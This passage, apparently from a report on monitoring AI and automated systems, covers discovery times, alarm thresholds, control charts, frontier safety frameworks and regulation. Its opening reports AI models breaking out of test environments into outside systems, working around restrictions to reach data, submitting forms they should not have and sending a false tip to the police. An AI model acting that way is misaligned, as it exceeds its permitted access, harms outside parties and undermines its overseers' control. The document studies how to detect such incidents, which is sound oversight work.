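| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April 2026 | 24 July | Up to 16 weeks |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January 2026 | August | 6 to 8 months |
| False tip to the police | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 72 days |

AISI discovered its case through general security monitoring, which flagged unusual data leaving its systems. It ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. It had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and is now introducing one.

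Anthropic found its first three incidents only because it searched its own records. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began the search two days later and identified the incidents the next day. By the time of its report, it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic might have taken much longer to find the incidents.

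That review missed a set of records, which is why the fourth incident was discovered only in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. An initial scan selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. If the search caught only half of such incidents, it would have had about a 6 percent chance of finding all four, so finding them is a useful check on the search. But Anthropic already knew what those four looked like, and a search for signs of internet access would miss a violation that left none.

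Anthropic discovered the false police tip less than three weeks after it reported on that search. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the newly disclosed cases into four kinds, including those where Claude submitted sensitive forms it should not have and those where it worked around restrictions to reach data. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins and says they had minimal real-world impact. The police department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. The delay mattered little because of the department's spam filter, but a false tip that reached a detective could have misdirected an investigation for two months.

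Time to discovery is an awkward metric because it can get worse when an organisation searches harder. After Anthropic's July review, its longest known delay was under four months. The August discovery raised that to at least six months, even though the company now knew more about its models' behaviour. An organisation that never examines old records will find only recent violations and so report a short average time to discovery.

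Planted violations also help measure how quickly violations are discovered. Suppose the lender uses its agent's account to open 20 files the agent should not open, without telling the people who monitor the agent. They notice 12 within a day and 3 more within a month, and the other 5 are still undiscovered after 90 days. An average discovery time would have to leave out those 5. The lender can instead report the percentage of all 20 that it discovered, which is 60 percent within a day and 75 percent within 90 days.

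The lender should measure the time it takes to notify the people affected separately from the time it takes to detect the incident. A customer whose bank statements went to a stranger cannot warn the bank until the lender tells them. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on a Friday and notified the affected organisations the following Monday. It contacted the White House's new AI unit about the later cases on 9 October, 11 days after it found the police tip. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that officials announced the same day that AI companies must notify affected parties.

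## Setting the threshold

Suppose the lender pays out loans the morning after its software approves them. Each evening it measures the share of the day's applications that the software approved. On ordinary days this share follows a normal distribution with an average of 50 percent and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Occasionally the credit bureau sends a file that leaves out people's debts, and the average rises to 57.4 percent. If the share exceeds a threshold, the lender holds the next morning's payouts while staff check the file.

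### How many alarms are real

Suppose a faulty file arrives on 1 day in 1,000. With a threshold of 54.1 percent, the metric detects 95 percent of these exits and raises a false alarm on 2 percent of normal days. Over 100,000 days, the results would be:

| | Faulty file | Normal day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 |
| No alarm | 5 | 97,902 | 97,907 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

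Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms are real, or about 4.5 percent. The metric separates good files from bad ones well, but normal days are so common that even 2 percent of them far outnumber the exits. If $\pi$ is the share of days with an exit, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate on normal days, then

$$P(\text{exit} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on the base rate, $\pi$. If faulty files arrived on 1 day in 100, 32 percent of alarms would be real, but if they arrived on 1 day in 10,000, only about 0.5 percent would be. The base rate is also hard to estimate, because five years of records would contain only about two faulty files, and staff may not have noticed both.

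### When an alarm is worth acting on

It can make sense to act on an alarm that is probably false. Let $p$ be the probability that the file is faulty, $C_{FA}$ the cost of holding payouts needlessly, and $C_M$ the cost of missing a faulty file. Holding payouts costs $(1-p)C_{FA}$ on average, and releasing them costs $pC_M$. Holding is cheaper when $pC_M > (1-p)C_{FA}$, which is the same as

$$p > \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA} + C_M}$$

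*Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (Motro, Ghosh and Bhat, 2017) derives this cut-off for cars that predict collisions. If an unnoticed collision is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the car should raise an alarm whenever the probability of a collision exceeds about 9 percent.

Suppose a needless pause costs the lender $10,000 in staff time and lost customers, and a missed exit costs 50 times as much, or $500,000. The cut-off is then 1 in 51, or about 2 percent. Since 4.5 percent of alarms are real, ignoring an alarm costs about $22,700 on average and acting on it costs about $9,500. The lender should therefore act on each alarm, although it will usually find nothing wrong.

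The rule assumes that holding payouts prevents the whole loss. If staff often miss the fault and release the money anyway, the benefit is smaller. In this example, acting on alarms is worthwhile only if it prevents at least 42 percent of the loss.

The probability also has to be accurate. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives an example from medical screening, where a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm and the cut-off is therefore one third. Patients in one group have a 40 percent chance of disease, so the model should flag them. An overconfident model, which pushes probabilities towards 0 or 1, puts their chance at 23 percent and does not flag them. This loses all the benefit of basing the cut-off on the harm each error does. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies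 the same cut-off to computer security alerts, but as a precaution also has an analyst look at alerts just below it when the model is very uncertain.

Motro and colleagues show that if the estimated probability is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, the error adds at most $\varepsilon(C_{FA} + C_M)$ to the average cost per decision. For the lender, an error of one percentage point could raise that average by up to $5,100. The probability has to be more accurate when a missed exit is more serious.

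An organisation can also choose a threshold without good probability estimates. *Alarm-Based Prescriptive Process Monitoring* (2018) tries different thresholds on past cases that its model has not seen, then uses the one with the lowest total cost. This works well when undesirable outcomes are common, but the lender has had only two faulty files in five years, so its threshold would be fitted to two particular days and might not suit others.

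### The threshold with the lowest cost

The 4.5 percent is an average over all alarms. On an evening when the approval share is 57.4 percent, the chance of a faulty file is about 48 percent, but at 54.1 percent it is only about 0.2 percent. The lender should therefore hold payouts only when the approval share is above 55.3 percent, where the chance of a faulty file reaches the 2 percent cut-off.

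| Threshold | False alarms per year | Exits detected | Alarms that are real | Average cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric | None | 0% | None | $182,500 |
| 54.1% | 7.3 | 95% | 4.5% | $82,000 |
| 55.3% | 1.4 | 85% | 18% | $42,000 |
| 56.0% | 0.5 | 76% | 36% | $49,000 |

Acting on every alarm at 54.1 percent costs less than having no metric, but about twice as much as using the best threshold, even though the best threshold misses three times as many exits. This result depends on all the assumptions in the example, including the base rate. If faulty files were ten times as common, the best threshold would be lower.

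### Many metrics at once

False alarms add up across metrics. If 20 independent metrics each raise a false alarm on 1 percent of normal days, staff will have at least one to investigate on about 18 percent of normal days ($1 - 0.99^{20}$). If the metrics tend to move together, false alarms fall on fewer days.

The lender can reduce the total by making each threshold stricter. A false alarm rate of 0.05 percent per metric brings the overall rate down to about 1 percent of days. But for normally distributed metrics, the chance of detecting a rise of three standard deviations in one of them falls from 75 to 39 percent. Alternatively, the lender could respond only when at least two metrics cross their thresholds on the same day, which would happen on 1.7 percent of normal days. It would then miss any fault that affects only one metric, such as a typing error in one cut-off. Dropping metrics that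 nobody would act on is usually better.

### Control charts

Factories have long used control charts to distinguish real changes from ordinary variation. The standard Shewhart chart plots a quantity over time and signals when a point is more than three standard deviations from the average. For the lender, the limits would be 44 and 56 percent. According to *New Sensitizing Runs Rules for Shewhart type Control Charts with Applications* (2010), an unchanged process produces a false alarm on 0.27 percent of points, or once every 370 on average. Engineers often add the Western Electric rules, which also signal for patterns such as a long run of points on one side of the average. These rules help detect small changes but reduce the average gap between false alarms to under 100 points.

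A Shewhart chart tests each point separately, so it is slow to detect a small change that persists. Suppose a software update raises the lender's average approval share from 50 to 52 percent. If 800 people apply each day, that is 16 extra approvals a day, but on most days the share will still be well within the limits.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations over time:

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + x_t - \mu_0 - k)$$

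Here $x_t$ is today's value, $\mu_0$ is the normal average and $S_0$ is zero. The chart signals when $S_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that subtracting $k$ makes the sum drift downwards while nothing has changed, and that resetting the sum to zero whenever it would become negative prevents a long normal period from hiding a later change. The best value of $k$ is half the change the organisation wants to detect. A larger $h$ gives fewer false alarms but slower detection.

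To detect a rise of 2 points, the lender sets $k$ to 1 point and $h$ to 10 points. Each day it adds to a running total the amount by which the approval share exceeds 51 percent, or subtracts the shortfall.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval share (%) | 53 | 51 | 54 | 50 | 52 | 54 | 52 | 51 | 55 |
| Cumulative sum | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 13 |

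The sum passes 10 on the ninth day, although no day came near enough to 56 percent to trigger the Shewhart chart.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, compares the two charts. Its figures are for a CUSUM with the same settings, measured in standard deviations, that looks for both rises and falls. Translated to the lender, the average number of days until a signal is:

| Change in the average approval share | Shewhart chart | CUSUM |
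|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 1 point | 155 | 38 |
| 2 points | 44 | 10 |
| 4 points | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 6 points | 2.0 | 2.6 |

For a change of 2 points, the lender would make about 170 extra approvals before the CUSUM signalled, compared with about 700 for the Shewhart chart. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster for large changes, so organisations often run both. If the lender ran both, it could expect a false alarm roughly every 200 days or somewhat less often.

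The chapter also describes an adjustment for restarting a process after a repair that may not have worked. Starting the sum at half of $h$ reduces the average time to detect a change of one standard deviation from 10.4 to 6.4 observations. The average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 to 430 observations. The lender could use this adjustment after each software fix.

Real data show similar advantages. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) tested a version of CUSUM on escalator maintenance records. The CUSUM chart signalled by the 16th observation, even with a limit strict enough to allow only one false alarm in about 3,000 observations. A Shewhart chart never signalled, even with a limit that allowed one false alarm every 50 observations. This is a single case, but it involved the kind of small, lasting change that a CUSUM is good at detecting.

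*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, 2024), a study led by the US Food and Drug Administration, applied control charts to medical images. The researchers simulated a hospital that processes 100 chest X-rays a day and raised the share of unsuitable images from 0–1 percent to 3–5 percent. Their method detected the change within two days with few false alarms. But this depended on how they measured the images. Charts of simple properties such as average brightness could not distinguish chest X-rays from other medical images.

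The published times to a false alarm also assume that the observations are independent. In an example from Bourazas, a chart designed to raise a false alarm every 200 observations raised one every 38 when each observation kept half of the previous one's deviation from the average. Loan applications may behave like this, since a busy advertising week affects several days in a row. The usual remedy is to predict each day's value from the days before it, then chart the difference between the predicted and actual values. The lender should also test any chart on its own past data before relying on the published figures.

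### Amber and red levels

A needless pause costs the lender $10,000, but an analyst can check the credit-bureau file for $200. The same cost rule therefore gives a much lower cut-off for checking the file, a probability of about 0.04 percent. Under the earlier assumptions, the probability reaches that cut-off when the approval share is about 53.2 percent.

The lender could therefore set an amber level at 53.2 percent, where an analyst checks the file, and a red level at 55.3 percent, where the lender also holds payouts. An unchanged process would cross the amber level about 20 times a year and the red level once or twice. The lender needs the red level because some checks miss the fault or don't finish before the morning.

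Some organisations act only when a metric stays above its threshold. Suppose faults last several days, a new one begins on 1 day in 1,000, and daily readings are independent. If the lender waits for two consecutive days above 54.1 percent before acting, the share of alarms that are real rises from 4.5 to about 69 percent. The lender still detects about 90 percent of faults, but each time it pays out an extra day's loans on a faulty file.

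This improvement depends heavily on false alarms being independent from one day to the next. If half of them continue into the next day, for example because of an advertising campaign, only about 8 percent of two-day alarms are real. A persistence rule filters out random noise well but is much less useful against ordinary events that last several days. It also misses any fault that lasts only one day.

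### Leaving time to respond

A threshold at the edge of the envelope signals only once the system is already outside. Fraunhofer's *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs* illustrates the problem with a car following another on a motorway. German drivers learn to keep a distance in metres equal to half their speed in kilometres per hour, so 50 metres at 100 kilometres per hour. If it starts to rain, that distance may suddenly be too short because the road is slippery. Slowing down to open a larger gap takes time, and the car in front could brake hard before then.

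Fraunhofer's researchers set thresholds for a car's braking capacity and for the time it needs to become safe again. These thresholds determine whether the car can continue driving or must make a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as stopping in a safe place.

The lender's metric for late payments has no such margin. Its threshold is the same as its limit, 6 percent, and it measures loans made a year earlier. If each month's loans turn out 0.25 percentage points worse than the previous month's, then by the time the metric reaches 6 percent, the loans the lender is making today will end up at 9 percent. To prevent this, the lender would need a threshold of 3 percent, but the normal rate is 4 percent, so the alarm would be on constantly. With the earlier sign, 30-day lateness in the third month, today's loans would be only 0.75 points worse than the ones being measured, which leaves room for a threshold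 between the normal rate and the limit.

### When people stop responding to alarms

At a threshold of 54.1 percent, the lender gets about seven false alarms a year and one real alarm roughly every three years. A duty manager could spend two years in the job without seeing a real alarm, and might reasonably start releasing payouts without checking.

Researchers have studied this problem, known as alert fatigue, mostly in hospitals. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed studies in which clinicians overrode 49 to 96 percent of drug safety alerts. This does not prove fatigue, because many of the alerts were unimportant and clinicians were right to override them. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker et al., 2017) offers more direct evidence. Primary care clinicians were about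 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received during the same visit. However, patients who trigger many reminders may also have more urgent problems, so fatigue may not explain the whole effect.

If staff respond less often when alarms are frequent, a more sensitive metric can lead them to act on fewer exits. Suppose one threshold detects 95 percent of exits and staff act on 90 percent of its alarms, so they act on about 86 percent of exits. Another detects 99 percent but raises so many false alarms that staff act on only 60 percent of them, and so on about 59 percent of exits. The lender should therefore record how often staff investigate an alarm before its deadline, as well as how often the metric is right. Planting faults would test whether staff still investigate properly.

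### Where the tolerated level comes from

Someone must quantify how bad a missed exit is to use the cost rule, and how much failure is tolerable to set a limit on results. Levy and Perl (2026) argue in *Bounding the Black Box* that engineering alone cannot supply these numbers. In aviation, a flight-control function may fail no more than once in a billion hours, a level that experts and the public came to accept over decades. Society similarly accepts some deaths in return for faster travel when it sets speed limits.

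Organisations often start from human performance. If two underwriters disagree on 12 percent of applications, requiring software to agree with an underwriter 99 percent of the time makes little sense. Human performance may still be too low a standard, because driving software that makes the same mistake as an average driver may repeat it across a whole fleet. The comparison also has to use similar cases. The lender's underwriters see mainly borderline applicants, so the software should have a lower error rate than theirs on the easy ones.

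Control chart limits are easy to set from past experience, but this treats whatever the organisation used to do as normal. If a lender had always declined too many women, its chart would be stable, and the threshold would detect a sudden worsening but not the original problem.

The law sometimes sets a numerical threshold. More often, according to Levy and Perl, it requires an organisation to manage risk without specifying how much is acceptable. They find this gap in the European Union's AI Act, the US government's voluntary risk framework and the Council of Europe's AI treaty.

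Where no outside standard exists, an organisation can state its own risk appetite, such as a maximum annual loss from faulty files. The figure should include losses to other people. A lender that counts only its own money will underestimate the harm of wrongly refusing a creditworthy applicant, because the applicant bears most of the loss. Levy and Perl propose that a competent authority publish the acceptable failure rate before anyone tests the system. This prevents a developer from choosing a limit its system has already met.

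### The four-fifths rule and statistical tests

The four-fifths rule is a well-known legal threshold that US federal agencies adopted in 1978 in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. If the hiring rate for one sex, race or ethnic group was below 80 percent of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treated the difference as evidence of adverse impact. The rule concerns employment, but people often use the same ratio to assess automated decisions in other fields.

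A fixed ratio is easy to calculate and explain, but does not account for chance. Suppose the lender applies it to approvals of men and women:

| Applicants in each group | Men approved | Women approved | Ratio | Four-fifths rule | Statistical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 45% | 0.75 | Signals | Consistent with chance |
| 5,000 | 60% | 50% | 0.83 | Does not signal | Far beyond chance |

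With 20 people in each group and the same true approval rate of 50 percent, the ratio would fall below four-fifths in about 46 percent of months, but with 5,000 in each group it would almost never do so. A statistical test has the opposite weakness: with enough applicants, it can detect a difference too small to matter. The *Uniform Guidelines* accounted for both problems. Smaller differences could count if they were both statistically and practically significant, and larger ones might not count if the numbers were small.

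The ratio also depends on whether the lender counts approvals or refusals. If it approves 98 percent of men and 92 percent of women, the ratio of women's approval rate to men's is 0.94, which seems acceptable. But it refuses women at four times the rate of men, 8 percent compared with 2 percent.

Even with a perfect sample, the four-fifths rule may test for the wrong norm. In the earlier example of two groups with different repayment rates, the software approved 74 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B, although creditworthy applicants had the same chance of approval in both. The ratio is 0.68, so the rule would signal that the software had left its envelope when it had not. The lender should apply its size limit and its statistical test to the comparison it promised, between equally creditworthy applicants.

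### Thresholds for the most advanced AI models

Setting a threshold is harder for developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, because many of the harms they worry about have never happened and so have no base rate. Since an international summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies have published frameworks that describe which capabilities would require stronger safeguards.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The median for the part on risk tolerance and thresholds was 17 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion in that part would still score only 39 percent, the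 lowest such figure for any part.

No company expressed the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI set a lower threshold for misuse, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but did not specify a tolerance for loss of control over an AI system.

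Measurable capability thresholds were also rare, and eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less on them. Many companies used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help to an attacker would count as meaningful. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself was an exception. It is met when progress equivalent to a new generation of models takes one fifth of the time it took in 2024, and this pace is sustained for several months. No company scored above 10 percent on measurable targets for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of attempts that get past a model's refusals.

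Stelling and colleagues rated Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta higher on qualitative thresholds because these companies used tiers, such as "High" and "Critical", with different responses. They considered Google DeepMind's mostly single-level thresholds less mature. This judgement is consistent with the lender's amber and red levels, since a less disruptive precaution should have an earlier trigger than a more disruptive one.

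The scores measure what companies commit to in writing, so a company could have good thresholds that it does not publish, or publish strict ones and ignore them. A company also gains points for having a threshold, even if it is too lenient. Some of the researchers belong to SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third. The assessment covered Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026, so Anthropic's score may no longer apply.

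### When a number would be false precision

Companies have some good reasons to avoid numerical limits. Nobody can estimate the probability of a first AI-assisted pandemic from past cases, and a limit of 0.1 percent might reflect little more than the confidence of the person who wrote it. Google DeepMind did not set explicit criteria for acceptable risk from misaligned models, on the grounds that its thresholds for them were still exploratory. Companies that set a number may also focus on whatever is easiest to test.

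A very low limit on failures may be impossible to check. Levy and Perl use one failure in a billion hours as the limit for an automatic braking system, and say that developers can calculate in advance how much testing they need. But a system would have to run for about 4.6 billion hours without a failure to demonstrate that rate directly with 99 percent confidence. A shorter test has to rely on assumptions about how failures are distributed. Levy and Perl acknowledge that their method depends on such an assumption. They also acknowledge that a system could meet a badly chosen limit and still be unsafe.

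A qualitative trigger can work well if people can tell when it has been met. The lender might suspend automatic approvals whenever staff find that someone has sold forged payslips to its applicants. A single confirmed sale is enough, so the lender does not need to estimate how many forgeries would be too many. "Serious concerns about fraud" would be a much weaker trigger, since two managers could disagree about whether it had been met.

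The main argument against leaving out numbers is that a company accepts some level of risk whether or not it states one. Stelling and colleagues point out that without a stated tolerance, the company's choice of safeguards sets that level implicitly, and outsiders cannot easily examine it. A stated number also makes it easier to notice when a company relaxes its standards. xAI's draft framework included specific capability thresholds, but the final version, released in August 2025, did not. Grok 4, which xAI released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds in cybersecurity tests.

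A rough estimate of the cost ratio is often enough to make a decision. At a threshold of 54.1 percent, the lender should act on its alarms as long as a missed exit costs more than about 21 times as much as a needless pause. Managers who disagree about whether the true ratio is 50 or 100 don't need to settle it, because they would act on the alarms either way. If one of them thinks it is 10, they need to find out why before they choose the threshold.

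## Who sets the metrics and how they are revised

The managers who disagree about that cost ratio all work for the lender, which loses business whenever an alarm stops its lending. Applicants also have a stake in the threshold, but none of them takes part in the discussion. An organisation therefore needs rules about who chooses its metrics, who may object to them, and how they can change once the system is in use.

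### What authorities require

US banking regulators let each bank set the performance thresholds for its own models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which replaced a 2011 letter (SR 11-7) on 17 April 2026, does not suggest a value for any threshold. It describes how a bank compares a model's outputs with real outcomes and looks for persistent deviations outside its thresholds. If it finds any, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model.

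It does describe who should question the bank's choices. "Effective challenge" means critical analysis by objective people with the right expertise, enough independence and enough standing in the organisation to get things changed. Standing is easy to overlook, but an analyst who showed that the lender's 6 percent limit on late payments was too loose would achieve little if the head of lending could ignore the finding.

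SR 26-2 has several gaps for a lender like the one in this example. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank just for not following it, although they can still act on illegal or unsafe practices. It excludes generative and agentic AI, so it would not cover the agent that collects missing paperwork. It also excludes rule-based software with no statistical theory behind it. The credit score is clearly a model, but this exclusion may apply to the rule that declines scores below 620, where a typing error moved the cut-off to 602.

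The guidance also defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, so a bank could follow it closely and measure only its own losses. Separate laws against discrimination protect applicants, but they do not specify which metric the bank should monitor. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces the same guidance and withdraws the regulator's 1997 guidance on credit scoring models. It adds that the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including the kinds of AI that SR 26-2 leaves out.

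In aviation, the applicant also proposes the numbers, but the regulator must approve them. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks an applicant, such as an aircraft manufacturer, to define metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods that will show whether the design assumptions still hold in service. The applicant also has to identify which data to record, which should include near misses and allow investigators to look for root causes.

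One method EASA anticipates is repeating the original safety analysis with data from service. Suppose the designers of a runway-detection system assumed that 2 percent of landings would be in fog. The system fails on 1 in 1,000 landings in fog and 1 in 100,000 others, or about 3 in 100,000 overall. If 6 percent of landings turn out to be in fog, the overall rate rises to about 7 in 100,000. The assumption that made the system acceptable no longer holds, even though its failure rate in each kind of weather has not changed.

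Issue 03 of the concept paper is a proposal, which EASA (2026) published with comments due by 12 August 2026. It extends the guidance to more AI techniques and to systems that may operate with no human user present. Neither Issue 02 nor Issue 03 is binding. EASA's plan for turning the guidance into rules, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, builds on Issue 02, and EASA has published a first set of proposed specifications. When Ryan (2026) described the work in September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA had not yet responded to comments on those specifications or published a second proposal.

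EASA's proposal would also initially prevent safety-related systems from continuing to learn in service, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. This makes metrics easier to interpret, because if errors increase in a system that cannot retrain itself, investigators can look for a change in its surroundings, its equipment or how the error rate is measured.

The European Union's AI Act applies to many more fields. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, to write a monitoring plan. The provider must also collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The provider therefore chooses most of the metrics and thresholds. National market surveillance authorities can demand documents and corrective action, and anyone who believes a provider has broken the Act can complain to them.

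An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as assessing people's creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

In the United States, medical device manufacturers can agree on future changes with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test each one, and their benefits and risks. The manufacturer proposes the tests and the pass marks, and the FDA reviews them before it authorises the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan. For example, it might retrain software that detects fractures as long as each new version still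 finds at least 90 percent of them in a specified test.

These plans cover changes that a manufacturer makes on purpose. A device's performance can also decline because hospitals or patients change. In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use, including which metrics to choose and what should trigger a response. It accepted comments until 1 December 2025 and described the request as information gathering, not as new policy.

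| Rules | Who chooses the numbers | Who may challenge them | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 | The bank | Independent experts working for the bank; supervisors if practices are unsafe or illegal | Current, but not enforceable |
| EASA's concept paper | The applicant | EASA, when it considers approval | Issue 03 is a proposal |
| AI Act, Article 72 | The provider | Market surveillance authorities, including after complaints | High-risk requirements apply from December 2027 or August 2028 |
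| FDA change plans | The manufacturer | The FDA, before authorisation | In use |

EASA, the FDA, the AI Act and SR 26-2 all leave the first choice of metrics and limits to the organisation that benefits from the system, partly because it knows most about how the system works and partly because no single number could suit every use. But an organisation can easily choose a limit that its system already meets. EASA and the FDA can refuse such a limit before the system goes into service. Under the AI Act, an authority will often see the limit only after a complaint or an incident, and under SR 26-2 an outsider may never see it.

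### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Smart Check scored welfare applications to help Amsterdam decide which ones to investigate for errors or fraud. The city tried to choose fair metrics before it let the software affect anyone, and withdrew the software when the results were poor. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) came out of an investigation of the project by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, which had access to the model and the city's test results.

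The city had good reason to be careful because, in an earlier scandal, the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, many of them with a migrant background. Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer people, find more of the applications that had problems, and avoid discrimination. It listed Smart Check in its public register of algorithms and chose a type of model whose workings staff could inspect. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, age and nationality.

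The city measured fairness by looking at people whom the model wrongly flagged. Because an investigation is intrusive, its norm was that no group should bear more of this burden than another. The first version of the model failed this test because it wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often, even though nationality was not among its inputs. The developers had trained it on records of about 3,400 past investigations, which covered only people whom the city had already decided to investigate.

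The team then reweighted the training data, which means making some past cases count for more than others. A standard formula gives each case from group $g$ with outcome $y$ the weight

$$w(g, y) = \frac{P(g)\,P(y)}{P(g, y)}$$

where each $P$ is a share of the training data. Suppose a city has records of 1,000 investigations and found problems in 240 of 400 cases involving migrants and 240 of 600 involving other people. The rates are 60 and 40 percent. The formula multiplies each migrant case with a problem by 0.8 and each one without a problem by 1.3. It does the reverse for the other group, with weights of 1.2 and about 0.87. Both groups then have a weighted rate of 48 percent, so the model can no longer improve its predictions on these records merely by working out who is a migrant.

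In Amsterdam's tests, reweighting reduced the bias against migrants. The city ran a live pilot on new applications for about three months in 2023. According to the reporters, Smart Check was no better than caseworkers at identifying applications that needed investigation, and it was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. The city ended the project that November.

The weights had balanced one characteristic in one set of past records, so they did not guarantee a balance between men and women, or between any groups among new applicants. Chance may also have contributed, since a short pilot produces few wrongful flags in each group. Suppose 300 men and 300 women have nothing wrong with their applications, and each has a 10 percent chance of a wrongful flag. The measured rates for men and women would still differ by 5 points or more in about 4 percent of pilots. If a city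 made six independent comparisons, it would have about a 22 percent chance of finding at least one such gap.

Amsterdam's Participation Council, an advisory body that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, opposed the project because it treated people who needed help as potential fraudsters. A fairness metric can compare how often the software wrongly flags different groups, but it cannot show whether the city should score them at all. The council had no power to stop the pilot.

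After the pilot, the city could have reweighted the data again or chosen a definition of fairness that Smart Check met. Either might have been defensible, but a test shows very little if a team keeps changing the model or the metric until the model passes. Ending the project was the safer response, but it did not show that the city's caseworkers were fair. To find that out, the city would have to apply the same metrics to their decisions.

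### Stock-market circuit breakers

US stock exchanges have publicly revised the threshold for market-wide circuit breakers several times. A circuit breaker stops trading when share prices fall too far in a day, to give investors time to assess the situation. The exchanges propose the rules, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal market regulator, publishes them for comment and decides whether to approve them.

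U.S. stock exchanges introduced circuit breakers in October 1988, a year after the Dow Jones index of large companies fell 22.6 percent in one day. Trading stopped for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points, about 12 percent of the index at the time, and for two hours if it fell 400. The Dow then rose for years while the thresholds stayed the same, so a smaller and smaller percentage fall was enough to stop trading. In early 1997, the exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points, having already shortened the halts.

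By about 2:35 p.m. on 27 October 1997, the Dow had fallen 350 points, or 4.5 percent, from its starting level of 7,715, which triggered a half-hour trading halt. Less than half an hour after trading resumed, the loss reached the second threshold, 550 points, and the market closed for the day. The SEC staff's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998) examined whether the second threshold had contributed to the fall it was meant to detect, because traders who feared being unable to sell later had a reason to sell at once.

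The fixed thresholds stayed in force after the conditions that justified them had gone, as did the mortgage-rate cap tied to the central bank's rate. In April 1998, the exchanges replaced the point thresholds with declines of 10, 20 and 30 percent and began recalculating the corresponding number of points every quarter.

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell almost 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within minutes. The largest fall was 9.2 percent, which was below the new thresholds, so the circuit breakers did not stop trading. Since April 2013, the thresholds have been falls of 7, 13 and 20 percent from the previous day's close. The exchanges also switched from the Dow to the S&P 500, which covers many more companies, and shortened the first two halts to 15 minutes.

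The 7 percent threshold stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. A working group of exchanges and investment firms studied those halts and concluded that the circuit breakers had worked as intended. In 2022 the SEC made the rules permanent. The exchanges were judging their own mechanism, but the SEC had to approve the rules and outsiders could comment on them.

### When to review a metric

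The exchanges' current rules require a review after every market-wide halt and whenever the S&P 500 falls more than 5 percent, although trading does not stop until the fall reaches 7 percent. The lender could similarly review its late-payment metric whenever the rate passes 5 percent, even though its limit is 6 percent. Near misses are more common than exits, so the lender would learn sooner whether the metric reacts as it should.

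A review should also follow an exit that no metric signalled, a change in how a data supplier defines or collects something, or evidence that staff have learned to improve the number without improving what it stands for. Regularly scheduled reviews are useful too, because a metric can become outdated without any incident. Someone who checked the Dow once a year in the early 1990s could have seen that 250 points was becoming a smaller share of the index.

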